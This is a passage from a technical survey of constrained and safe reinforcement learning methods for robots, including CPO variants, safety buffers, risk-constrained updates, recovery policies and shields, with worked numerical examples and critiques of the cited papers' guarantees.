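For the surrogate update, they prove only worst-case bounds like CPO's. The bound on the fall in return is the same, and the bound on the new cost is the predicted cost plus CPO's error term, with δ replaced by δ − βB, the part of the budget left for the KL divergence. In the example, the remaining budget is about 0.46 instead of 0.5, which shrinks the error term by 4% if ε_C stays the same. This makes no practical difference at ordinary settings, where CPO's error term can exceed the largest possible cost.

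The paper also states that as β grows without limit, the bound guarantees that the cost will not rise, but this does not follow. In the example, a very large β gives a step close to (0.71, −0.71), which uses almost no barrier budget and almost the whole KL budget. The predicted cost stays constant, but the error term is as large as CPO's.

The stronger theorems concern an idealised process in which the parameters move continuously in the direction H_C⁻¹g, with exact gradients. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this *flow* never leaves the feasible set if it starts inside. In the two-parameter example, the slack m shrinks at a rate of m/(m + 2β). With β = 1, the rate is 0.091 at a slack of 0.2 and 0.0099 at a slack of 0.02. The flow slows down almost in proportion to the remaining slack, so it does not reach the limit in finite time.

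A second theorem states that the return converges to the best feasible return. If several policies achieve it, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by the exact constrained divergence. Both theorems require:

- finite sets of states and actions
- a barrier function φ with an infinitely steep slope at the limit
- a parametrisation that can represent every policy and in which every small change of policy corresponds to some change of parameters.

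The theory also makes the standard assumption that every policy visits every state with positive probability. A typical robot has continuous states and a network of limited size, so it fails the first condition and, in general, the third.

A real update also takes a finite step, so it can cross the cost limit, whereas the flow would slow down near it. If the return gradient in the example were (1, 1), the same as the cost gradient, and the slack were 0.2, the quadratic step would raise the predicted cost by 0.43, and only the line search would prevent a violation. Milosevic and colleagues infer from the flow that C-TRPO stays feasible if δ is small enough and the advantages are accurate enough, but they do not say how small or how accurate.

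### Central Path PPO

C-TRPO requires the same computationally intensive second-order calculations as TRPO, and its barrier is undefined for infeasible policies. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues remove both drawbacks by turning the barrier into a penalty in PPO's objective.

They first set separate limits on the barrier and the KL divergence, and switch to the logarithmic barrier. This barrier depends only on u/m, so for updates that raise the cost, limiting it is equivalent to requiring u ≤ w·m, where w is between 0 and 1. Each such update may use at most a fraction w of the remaining slack. Their experiments use w = 0.05, which corresponds to a barrier limit of about 0.0013.

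The policy then maximises

surrogate return − κ·max(0, u − min(m, w·m)),

with PPO's clipping in place of an explicit KL constraint. For a feasible policy, the minimum is w·m. For an infeasible policy, m is negative and the minimum is m itself, so the penalty acts until the predicted cost is back at the limit. With w = 1, the method is identical to P3O.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current cost is 5. The next update may raise the cost by 1, the one after by 0.95, and so on, so the slack halves about every 14 updates. The cost can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but no update is predicted to reach it. This gradual approach resembles the *central path*, the curve that the solutions of a barrier problem trace as the barrier weakens.

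Milosevic and colleagues argue that following this path also improves the final return. For a neural network, the boundary between feasible and infeasible policies is curved, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum. They support this argument with experiments but do not prove it.

Their theorems concern a single update. In the first, as in P3O's, the penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The proof in the appendix requires κ to be strictly larger. If the two are equal, the penalised problem can also have infeasible solutions. For example, if the return is x and the limit is x ≤ 1, the optimal multiplier is 1, and at κ = 1 every x above 1 scores the same as x = 1. The proof also needs a concave objective and convex constraints, which the surrogates provide over the set of all policies but not over a network's parameters.

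The second result is that the linear rule matches the barrier for some choice of w if the update does not lower the predicted cost. The two differ for updates that do lower it, because only the barrier restrains large reductions in cost.

Neither result bounds the true cost after an update. Milosevic and colleagues aim only for safe convergence, not for every policy along the way to be safe, which is enough for training in simulation. The penalty is defined everywhere, so training can start from an infeasible policy and pass through others without a separate recovery phase. They also change κ linearly during training, accepting less strictness in some phases to get a better final policy.

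### Why CPO can fail at a zero limit

A hard constraint sets d = 0, so the slack is never positive and C-TRPO's barrier cannot operate. While the policy still has any cost, C-TRPO can only make recovery updates. CPO has the same problem. Wagner and colleagues show with a two-state example that recovery updates can permanently rule out the best safe policy.

We can picture their example as a robot at the door of a workshop. In the first state it either enters, which earns a reward, or stays outside. Inside, it moves either fast, which sometimes injures someone, or slowly, which is safe. The best policy always enters and moves slowly. Its cost is zero, and its return is γ because the reward arrives one step after the start.

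Let p be the probability of entering and q the probability of moving fast once inside. The expected cost is proportional to p·q. Suppose both probabilities start strictly between 0 and 1. CPO then proceeds as follows:

1. The KL divergence is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy sometimes takes. Both p and q therefore stay above zero, and so does the cost.
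2. Since no policy in the trust region has zero cost, CPO makes a recovery update every time.
3. A recovery update never raises p. If one did, restoring the old p and keeping the new q would give a policy with a lower cost and a smaller KL divergence, so the update would not have been optimal.

The return can therefore never exceed γ times the initial value of p. If the robot initially enters 10% of the time, CPO can reach at most 10% of the best safe return.

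The result is worse than this bound suggests, because recovery updates lower both probabilities. If p and q both start at 50%, γ is close to 1 and the updates are very small, a recovery update initially takes one percentage point off p for every two it takes off q. By the time q reaches zero, p has fallen to about 33%. The final policy is safe, but it stays outside two-thirds of the time, so it earns only a third of the available return.

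### Requiring only part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring less of each update. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. The update then solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_old) − β·(J_C(π_old) − c*) and average KL ≤ δ.

Wagner and colleagues call β the *safety bias*; it is unrelated to the β in C-TRPO. With β = 0.75, the value in their main experiments, each update must achieve at least 75% of the largest possible cost reduction and can raise the return within that constraint. This problem always has a solution, so SB-TRPO needs no separate recovery phase. Setting β = 1 reproduces CPO at a zero limit, including its recovery updates, except that SB-TRPO selects the policy with the highest return when several reach the same lowest cost.

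In the workshop example with both probabilities at 50%, a small exact update with β = 0.75 lowers q by about 13 percentage points for every point it raises p. The robot learns to move slowly inside and starts to enter more often.

The working algorithm replaces the true return and cost by TRPO's usual approximations. It computes the best step for the return, Δ_r, and the best step for lowering the cost, Δ_c, each within the trust region, and mixes them:

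x = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c.

It chooses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that achieves the required fraction of the cost reduction in the linear approximation. A line search then checks the KL divergence and the surrogate cost, but requires only that the surrogate cost does not rise. Wagner and colleagues also derive an exact solution of the approximate problem, but avoid it because it is numerically fragile when the curvature matrix is large or badly conditioned.

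Mixing gives up some of the advantage. In the workshop example, the mixed step at first lowers p by one point for every three points it lowers q, and it starts to raise p only once q has fallen to about 10%.

### What is proved for SB-TRPO

The main theorem covers the exact update and assumes finite sets of states and actions, true values of return and cost, and an exact solution at every step. From any starting policy, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value whenever 0 < β ≤ 1. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the best return among the policies with that lowest cost. The workshop example shows why the result about return excludes β = 1.

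The proof relies on mixtures of policies, as the zero-duality-gap theorem does. If the cost stopped falling before it reached its minimum, mixing in a little of a lowest-cost policy would reduce the cost further while staying within the trust region. Once the cost is near its minimum, mixing in a little of the lowest-cost policy with the highest return meets the required cost reduction and raises the return.

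Unlike the theory of Lagrangian methods, this theorem does not assume that any policy has a cost strictly below the limit, so it applies to hard constraints. The exact update also never raises the cost during training. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how many updates a robot needs.

A second theorem covers the mixed step. It assumes exact gradients and smooth returns and costs, and it concerns a sufficiently short step in the chosen direction:

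- If the cost gradient is not zero, the cost falls.
- If β is below 1, the return gradient is not zero, and the cost-reducing step Δ_c does not itself lower the return to first order, the return does not fall.

The condition on Δ_c fails when safety and reward conflict directly, as they do in the two-parameter example. With a cost limit of zero and a current cost of 1.5, the best cost-reducing step is the recovery update, which lowers the return. With β = 0.75, μ is 0.85 and the mixed step is (−0.46, −0.60).

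| Update from a cost of 1.5 | Change in return | Predicted cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery update of CPO and C-TRPO | −0.71 | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO, mixed step | −0.46 | 0.44 |
| SB-TRPO, exact solution of the approximate problem | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| PCPO, which leaves the trust region | −0.25 | 0 |

The mixed step loses less return than the recovery update but also reduces cost less. Most of its loss comes from the mixing rule, since the exact solution achieves the same cost reduction and loses only 0.06. The mixed step has a KL divergence of 0.29, so it leaves over 40% of the trust-region budget unused. In this example, the mixed step avoids losing return only if β is below about 0.29, whereas the exact solution does so up to about 0.71.

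Rare violations cause a separate problem. In their main experiments, Wagner and colleagues estimate cost advantages from recorded costs alone, without a learned value function. If a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient and μ are both zero, so SB-TRPO takes an ordinary TRPO step towards higher return. Such batches are common when violations are rare, as with Policy B in the first section. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a feasible policy receives no information about how close it is to becoming unsafe, and they recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards on the deployed robot.

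## What safety buffers guarantee

A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between the limit used in training and the limit the robot must stay within. The term covers several techniques. A designer can tighten the limit or inflate the cost, leave room for variation between episodes, include the remaining budget in the policy's input, or move the limit during training.

The simplest buffer lowers the limit from d to d − m. This also lowers CPO's worst-case cost bound by m, so a large enough m would guarantee that the policy meets the true limit. But at γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, m would have to be 140, or 20 under the tighter version of the bound. Both values exceed a discounted limit of 2.5, so in practice engineers choose m by trial.

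A small margin can still absorb sampling error. If the average cost of 200 ant episodes is typically wrong by 0.7, as in the earlier example, a margin of 1.4 is enough for about 98% of batches. But over 1,000 updates, about 23 batches would underestimate the cost by more than the margin.

A margin on average cost does not rule out rare disasters. Policy B from the first section has 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40, an average of 25 per episode, so lowering the limit from 25 to 20 excludes it. But a policy with 1,000 violations in one episode out of 50 averages exactly 20 and still meets the limit.

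### Cost shaping in CPO

Achiam and colleagues leave the limit alone and raise the cost. They replace C by

C⁺ = C + α·P,

where P is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network makes this prediction, and CPO retrains it after every batch. For the ant and the humanoid, T was 20 steps.

Because P is never negative, any policy that keeps the shaped cost return below d also keeps the true cost return below d, even if the predictions are wrong. Poor predictions only misplace the buffer, or remove it if the network always outputs a value near zero.

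Suppose the ant runs into an unsafe area and leaves after five steps, for a true cost of 5. If the network predicts the entry perfectly, each of the 20 steps before it also costs 1, so the shaped cost is at least 25. The extra cost also marks the states that lead to danger, which is useful when violations are rare. But the network is trained on recorded entries into unsafe states, so it has little training data until some have happened.

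The weight α needs tuning. Achiam and colleagues used 1 in most tasks but 0.01 in the task where an ant gathers apples and avoids bombs, which had a cost limit of 0.2. With a weight of 1, a single bomb predicted 20 steps ahead would add 20 to the cost, 100 times the limit. With a weight of 0.01, it adds 0.2, which raises the total cost of each bomb from 1 to 1.2. The limit then allows about one bomb every six episodes instead of one every five.

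"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with and without cost shaping. Shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the limit without it. Most of the paper's main training curves show the shaped cost, so when a curve settles at the limit, the true cost is below it. The robot could have used this remaining allowance to earn more reward.

### Margins that shrink during learning

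A fixed margin reduces return throughout training, although estimates are usually worst at the start. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, therefore start with a wide margin and shrink it. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, is a Lagrangian method that damps oscillations in the same way as the method of Tran and colleagues. This damping leaves the policy slightly above its limit. The margin is meant to cancel that excess, along with the errors from optimisation and from estimating an unknown environment.

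For each episode t, the proof bounds the violation by the sum of these errors minus the margin, or by zero if the margin is larger. The margin shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), no faster than any of the errors, so eventually it is at least as large as their sum and the total violation stops growing.

The main theorem bounds *cost regret*, the total amount by which the cost return exceeded the limit during training, with no credit for safe episodes. With high probability, the cost regret over T episodes stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. Two earlier methods whose final policy also converges have bounds that grow as T^(6/7) and T^0.93.

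In exchange, the total shortfall in return over T episodes can grow as T^(5/6), compared with √T for the best methods whose guarantees cover only an average policy. The bound on the average shortfall per episode falls as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

The proof also bounds how much return is lost by adding the margin. Suppose the limit on average cost is 25, the best policy reaches it, and a safe policy has a cost of zero. Using the safe policy in 4% of episodes and the best policy in the rest lowers the average cost to 24. A margin of 1 therefore lowers return by at most 4% of the difference in return between the two policies. This bound is larger for the same margin when there is less room below the limit, and if the limit is zero, no policy can satisfy any margin.

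FlexDOME must be given the amount of slack in the constraints, but it does not need a safe policy in advance. The theorem also assumes fixed-length episodes and finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm keeps a table of estimates for every state and action.

The constant can be very large. During an initial period, the margin may be too wide for any policy to meet, so the theorem assumes the largest possible violation in every episode of that period. The bound on the period's length grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. Ignoring other constants, the bound is about 2 million episodes for a five-step task and 10²⁷ for a 1,000-step one.

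Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random five-step problems with 20 states. The safety margin prescribed by their theorem starts above 40 even when its problem-dependent constant is set to 1, while the total cost of a five-step episode cannot exceed 5. They multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ to make the algorithm less conservative. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero, but the experiment did not test the theorem's margin.

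The violation eventually becomes exactly zero, according to a further theorem. The violation is the amount by which the *expected* cost exceeds the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it.

### Leaving room for bad episodes

Two extensions of CPO also estimate the standard deviation σ of the episode cost and make the margin proportional to it. Kim and Oh point out in *TRC* (2022) that the wider of two normal distributions with the same mean exceeds a failure threshold more often.

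Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d to a chosen α. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ below d and standard deviation σ:

P(cost ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most α if

μ + σ·√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

Suppose d = 25, σ = 5 and α = 5%. The square root is then 4.36, so the margin is 21.8 and the mean cost must be at most 3.2. If the designer knew that costs followed a normal distribution, a margin of 8.2 would be enough and the mean could be as high as 16.8.

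| Allowed chance of exceeding 25 | Largest mean, Cantelli | Largest mean, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| 1% | none | 13.4 |
| 0.1% | none | 9.5 |

Cantelli's margin is wide because it must cover the worst distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. In the 5% row, the worst case is a robot whose cost is about 2 in 95% of episodes and 25 in the rest. A controller that usually works but occasionally fails badly has a cost distribution like this. If costs were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, they would exceed 25 in only about seven episodes in a million.

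At 1%, no policy can satisfy the constraint unless σ is below about 2.5, however low its mean cost. The inequality is stricter than necessary here because it does not account for costs being non-negative. Any policy with a mean cost of 0.25 exceeds 25 in at most 1% of episodes, whatever its standard deviation, yet it would violate Canary's constraint if σ were 5.

#### How Canary estimates the spread

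CPO's surrogates work only for quantities that are sums over time steps. Canary expresses the square of an episode's total cost as such a sum by assigning each step the value c² + 2yc, where c is the step's cost and y is the episode's total cost before that step. For example, three violations of cost 1 are assigned 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the square of 3. Because this value depends on y, the value functions and the policy need y as part of the state.

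Canary then makes a CPO-style update with two constraints, one on the mean and one on the margin. The mean needs its own limit because Canary squares the margin condition into (1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², which can also hold when the mean is above d. With σ = 5 and α = 5%, for example, a mean of 47 would satisfy it. If one update cannot bring the mean back to d, Canary only lowers the mean. If the update can do that but cannot meet the margin condition, Canary widens the margin as far as it can while keeping the predicted mean within d.

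#### What Canary guarantees

A policy that actually satisfies both constraints also satisfies the limit on probability, but the update does not guarantee such a policy. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the new constraint. The extended bound has the same factor of 1/(1−γ)², and some of its terms are also multiplied by 1/α − 1, which is 49 for α = 2%. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, for which 1/(1−γ)² is infinite. They state that no version of the update guarantees that the policy will satisfy the limit.

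Canary met the probability limit without satisfying its own constraint in two of the three tasks, one with an ant that has a limited battery and one with a point robot that must avoid hazards on the way to a goal. At α = 2%, the mean should be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit.

| | Ant with battery | Point robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from mean to limit (median over runs) | 6.1σ | 5.0σ |
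| Chance of exceeding the limit, by Cantelli's inequality | at most 2.6% | at most 3.8% |
| Chance predicted by a normal distribution | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Measured frequency | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The measured frequencies are below the 2% target because the real distributions were milder than Cantelli's worst case. They are also tens of thousands to millions of times higher than a normal distribution predicts, so the smaller margin in the first table would be dangerous for these robots.

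Canary gives up a lot of return for this safety. The ant earned a return of 81 with Canary and 203 with a version of CPO that limits the probability directly, but the CPO version exceeded the limit in 3.0% of episodes. Canary also failed in 4 of 30 runs in the point-robot task and in another 4 runs in a small grid world.

Its estimates stay accurate at small α only if most episodes have some cost, as they do when the cost is battery use. A cost such as a collision with a person should occur in at most one episode in 1,000. At that rate, a batch of 200 episodes usually contains no cost, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero.

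#### TRC and the average of the worst episodes

A limit on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold ignores how bad the worst episodes are. Policy B exceeds a cost of 25 in only 2.5% of episodes, so it satisfies a 5% limit despite 1,000 violations in each of those episodes. TRC instead limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 5%, half of Policy B's worst episodes have a cost of 1,000 and half have none, so its CVaR is 500, far above a limit of 25.

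TRC estimates this average by assuming a normal distribution, for which the CVaR is μ + kσ, with k depending only on α. Averaging the extreme episodes directly would give a noisy estimate or require many more episodes. For Policy B, σ is 156 and k is 2.06, which gives 347 instead of 500. Policy B still fails, but the formula understates how bad its worst episodes are. Kim and Oh used α = 12.5% in their experiments, so k was 1.65. With σ = 5 and a limit of 25, the mean could then be as high as 16.8, the same as in the normal column for a 5% chance.

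Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the CVaR of a new policy, but their algorithm, TRC, drops the bound's error term because it would make the steps too small. CPO also drops its error term and can still bound the resulting error through δ. But TRC's error term depends on the largest policy change in any state, which a limit on the average KL divergence does not control. The term also has σ in its denominator, so the bound gets looser as the robot's costs vary less. As implemented, TRC therefore has no worst-case guarantee, even if costs are normally distributed.

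Kim and Oh also do not isolate how much the safety buffer reduces reward. They note that return tends to fall as violations fall, and they compare methods by return divided by one plus the number of violations, so a more cautious method can score higher even if its return is lower.

### Giving the policy its remaining budget

The methods so far adjust the training problem, but apart from Canary's, the policies they train have no information about how much cost the robot has already incurred during an episode. Suppose the limit is 25 and two routes meet at a crossing. The robot arrives with an accumulated cost of 5 by the first route or 20 by the second, and a shortcut ahead adds 15. The robot should take the shortcut only if it came by the first route, but an ordinary policy receives the same state in both cases.

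Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ_c,

where cₜ is the cost of the step and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, the robot subtracts each cost from its budget. At the crossing, z is 20 or 5, and the policy can learn to take the shortcut only when z is at least 15.

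With discounting, an unspent budget grows because later costs count for less. With a discount factor of γ_c = 0.99 and an initial budget of d = 25, a robot that incurs no cost for 138 steps has a budget of 100. If each violation has a cost of 1, the robot can then violate the constraint at every step forever and stay within the discounted limit. An undiscounted budget avoids this problem in tasks of fixed length.

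#### What "almost surely" means

Sauté RL also changes the reward so that the robot receives the usual reward while z ≥ 0 and a fixed penalty −n at every step after the budget runs out. This removes the constraint from the problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it, including ordinary TRPO and PPO. A designer can vary the initial budget during training to obtain one policy for a range of limits.

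"Almost surely" means with probability 1, so this is the intermediate requirement from the first section, that the total cost of every episode must stay within d. It becomes a hard constraint only when the budget d is zero.

An infinite penalty would enforce the requirement exactly. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the best achievable value of the finite-penalty problem converges to that of the infinite one if the task costs are bounded and the dynamics satisfy mild continuity conditions. The theorem does not give the required size of n. If a risky manoeuvre earns 10 extra and has a 1% chance of exhausting the budget, a total penalty below 1,000 makes it worthwhile. At a 0.1% chance, the penalty must be at least 10,000 to deter it, and for any finite penalty, a small enough risk is still worth taking.

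The infinite penalty doesn't help if disturbances can push the robot over its budget under every policy. Every policy then has an infinitely bad expected score, so a reckless policy scores the same as a careful one.

The robot must also measure its costs while it operates to update z. A simulator can report every contact, but a physical robot may lack the sensors to do so. The penalty applies only after the robot exceeds its budget, so a robot with a budget of 1 can still choose an action that costs 5. A control barrier function instead restricts each action in advance, but it requires a model of the robot.

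### Changing the limit during training

Once the budget is part of the state, a designer can also change its starting value between updates. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. Their method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the target, because they had observed that training with lower budgets usually caused smaller bursts of cost.

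One version uses a proportional-integral controller. Suppose the planned budget is 10 and the latest batch has a cost of 6. With a proportional gain of 0.1 and no integral term, the controller raises the budget by 0.4. If the cost is 16, it lowers the budget by 0.6. The controller also caps the size of each change. The other version uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each choice, to learn when to raise, keep or lower the budget. Its rewards favour lowering the budget after a clear violation and raising it when the cost is well below the current budget.

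Simmer assumes that the robot can solve the task at every budget in the schedule, so the designer must know how strict the first one can be. It gives no bound on violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues call "next to impossible" to avoid completely when learning without a model. The buffer also shrinks as the budget rises. If the budget goes from 5 to 25, the buffer falls from 20 to 0, and the final policy is trained against the true limit.

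Constrained Policy Optimization with Extra Safety Budget (ESB-CPO) does the reverse, loosening the limit early in training to allow more exploration and tightening it later. Under a strict limit, an untrained policy may need many recovery updates, which can cause the lasting loss of return seen in the workshop example.

A working limit above the true limit acts as a negative buffer. Suppose the true limit is 25 and the working limit falls steadily from 40 to 25 over 100 updates. A policy that met every working limit exactly would accumulate a cost regret of about 750. If the working limit rose from 5 to 25 instead, such a policy would have no cost regret. Neither figure includes CPO's error term. Starting with a looser limit can therefore make sense in a simulator, where only the final policy has to be safe, but on a physical robot it permits violations from the first update.

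## What recovery policies and safety filters guarantee

The methods so far change how a policy learns, and the robot then executes whatever action the policy chooses. Recovery policies and safety filters instead check each action before the robot executes it and replace those that look dangerous. CPO's recovery update, despite the similar name, changes the policy's parameters between batches and cannot stop an action. Checking every action can support a much stronger guarantee than a low average cost, provided the check identifies dangerous actions correctly.

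### Recovery RL step by step

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a task policy for reward alone and a recovery policy for safety alone. A *safety critic* determines which of the two controls the robot. It estimates the risk of an action as

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ],

where c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A violation ends the episode, so with γ_risk = 1 the risk is the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller γ_risk, distant violations count for less.

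The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Collect offline data that contain violations. For a navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random points and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. In one such task, 455 of the 8,000 recorded transitions contained a violation. The data need not show the robot succeeding at its task.
2. Train the safety critic on these data by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation above. Train the recovery policy to choose actions with low estimated risk.
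3. Let the task policy propose an action. If its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε_risk, the robot executes it.
4. If the risk is higher, execute the recovery policy's action instead.
5. Store the transition twice: with the *proposed* action for the task policy, and with the *executed* action for the recovery policy and the critic.
6. Update all three networks and return to step 3.

Suppose γ_risk = 0.8 and ε_risk = 0.3, the settings for the navigation task above. The task policy proposes driving straight on, which would certainly hit an obstacle in four steps. An accurate critic gives this action a risk of 0.8⁴ = 0.41, above ε_risk, so the recovery policy takes over and turns left, an action with an estimated risk of 0.10. The robot reaches a safe state, where the next action has an estimated risk of 0.05. The training target for the left turn is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the update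 lowers its estimated risk from 0.10 towards 0.04.

Recovery RL trains the task policy on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy executed a different one. If the task policy proposes driving straight on and the robot turns left instead, the data pair the proposal with the robot's position after the left turn. The task policy can then learn that proposing to drive straight on here leads to a detour, which it could not learn if the data listed the left turn as the action. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed its simulated task.

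### Why separate policies help, and how they fail

A Lagrangian method trains one policy on reward and cost together, so a change in the multiplier ν can undo progress on the task. In Recovery RL, the task policy has no cost term, and the recovery policy only has to escape danger, which is often easier than finishing the task. The critic also learns from supervised violations in the offline data, so the robot needs fewer uncontrolled ones later.

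The scheme depends on the critic, which can be wrong in states unlike its training data. If the critic rates a dangerous action as low-risk, nothing else stops the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was active when violations happened. It was never active during violations on a physical surgical robot, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, it was active in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed or took over too late.

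A hand-over can come too late even if the critic is exactly right. A robot that drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and brakes at up to 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, a collision becomes unavoidable at least ten steps before impact. The exact risk at that point is at most 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, below the threshold of 0.3. The risk exceeds the threshold only five steps before impact, which is too late to stop. A larger γ_risk or a smaller ε_risk would bring the hand-over forward. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a γ_risk spreads high risk estimates across the whole space, so the critic no longer separates safe states from dangerous ones.

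The example also shows that ε_risk does not limit the probability of an accident. A collision that is certain to happen in six steps has a discounted risk of 0.26, which is below the threshold of 0.3.

The task policy may also never learn to be safe by itself. Once the recovery policy takes over, every dangerous action the task policy proposes has the same outcome, so the training data contain no signal favouring mildly dangerous actions over reckless ones. The recovery policy must therefore stay active on the robot after training.

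The two policies can also work against each other. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) describe a robot whose goal lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives it forward into the risky zone, the recovery policy drives it back out, and the robot can keep moving back and forth even after training has converged. To address this, they add a bonus to the task reward in risky states, which grows as the proposed action gets closer to the recovery action. They prove that, with a large enough weight on the bonus, the recovery action has the best *immediate* reward in a risky state. Over a whole episode, however, a positive bonus available only in risky states could also reward the robot for staying there.

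Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. They point out that if the critic and recovery policy stopped changing after the offline phase, the task policy would face an ordinary, fixed learning problem and the usual theory would apply, but in the actual algorithm both keep changing, even within an episode.

### Comparing each action with a backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, address the problem that the task policy never learns to be safe by itself. Their method, SAILR, intervenes when a proposed action is much riskier than the backup policy's own choice in the same state:

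Q_fail(s, a) − Q_fail(s, backup) > η.

Q_fail is the estimated chance of failure if the backup policy takes over after the action, and η is a threshold. Suppose the backup fails 4% of the time from some state and the proposed action raises this to 4.5%. With η = 0.01, SAILR allows the action because the increase is only 0.005. Under a fixed risk limit of 3%, the backup would take over, although it would hardly improve the robot's chances.

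After an intervention, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the episode is recorded in the task policy's data as ending with a reward of −1. The task policy then learns to avoid interventions through an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, so that the robot can eventually run without the backup.

The performance-difference identity, with the backup as the old policy, can bound the risk of failure during training. If the estimates are exact, each permitted action adds at most η to the backup's discounted chance of failure, and these additions total at most η/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point, whereas the bound for an η of 0.01 does not rule out certain failure.

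For the final policy, running without the backup, Wagener and colleagues prove that

- its discounted chance of failure is at most the backup's plus ε
- its return is at most 2P/(1−γ) + ε below that of the best safe policy.

Here ε is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best return in the modified problem with the −1 penalties, and P is the chance that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention. The theorem does not require a model of the robot, and the backup has to be safe only from the starting state.

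The same ε appears in both bounds, but the safety bound is useful only if ε is very small. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the largest possible return at γ = 0.99 is 100. A policy within 1% of that maximum is a good result for reinforcement learning, but its ε can be as high as 1, and the safety bound then allows failure with probability 1. Keeping the extra risk to 0.1% requires an ε of 0.001, or one part in 100,000 of the largest return. The intervention rule also limits exploration. If the best policy would trigger it in 1% of cases, the return can fall short by 2, and at 50% the bound on return guarantees nothing.

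### Spending a budget in expectation

ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, keeps the CMDP's limit on expected cost but enforces it on every choice of action. Like Sauté RL, it adds a budget to the state, but its budget limits the expected cost from the current state onwards rather than the cost that actually occurs in each episode.

Suppose a robot chooses once between a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a detour, with a reward and cost of 0. If the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time. A conventional filter would always block the shortcut, and Sauté RL would penalise it because its cost exceeds the budget.

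The policy in ProSh outputs a probability for each action, together with a share of the budget. The *shield* then mixes in just enough of a backup action to bring the expected cost within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the policy would take the shortcut with probability 0.8. The shield chooses the detour with probability (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8 = 62.5% and otherwise leaves the choice to the policy. The robot then takes the shortcut with probability 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, which uses exactly the budget.

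In a longer task, the shield needs to know the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. A learned *backup critic* Q_b estimates it. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If the starting budget x₀ covers the estimated minimum cost, every shielded policy satisfies

J_C(π) ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1−γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. (A second theorem in the paper has an extra factor of γ_c in the error term.) The bound holds for every policy during training, however much the latest update changed it, because the shield acts after the policy has proposed its probabilities. CPO's bound depends on the size of the policy change.

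At γ_c = 0.99 the error term is 200Δ. If the critic is wrong by at most 0.05 everywhere, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 10, so a designer who needs to stay within a limit of 25 would have to set the budget at 15. An error of 0.5 allows an excess of 100, which is the largest possible discounted cost if each step costs at most 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ tends to zero, such as Q-learning with a complete table of states and sufficient exploration. For a robot with continuous states, a designer can test the critic in states the robot has visited, but Δ also covers the states it has never visited.

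The shield also keeps the best achievable return, up to the critic's error, but the proof covers only deterministic environments. When the next state is random, ProSh passes the same surplus to every possible outcome. Giving more of the surplus to outcomes where it would increase return more might work better, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning how to divide it. Even with a perfect critic, the safety guarantee concerns expected cost, so Policy B from the first section would still satisfy a limit of 25.

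### Control barrier functions

Control engineers guarantee more by using a model of the robot. They write its motion as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

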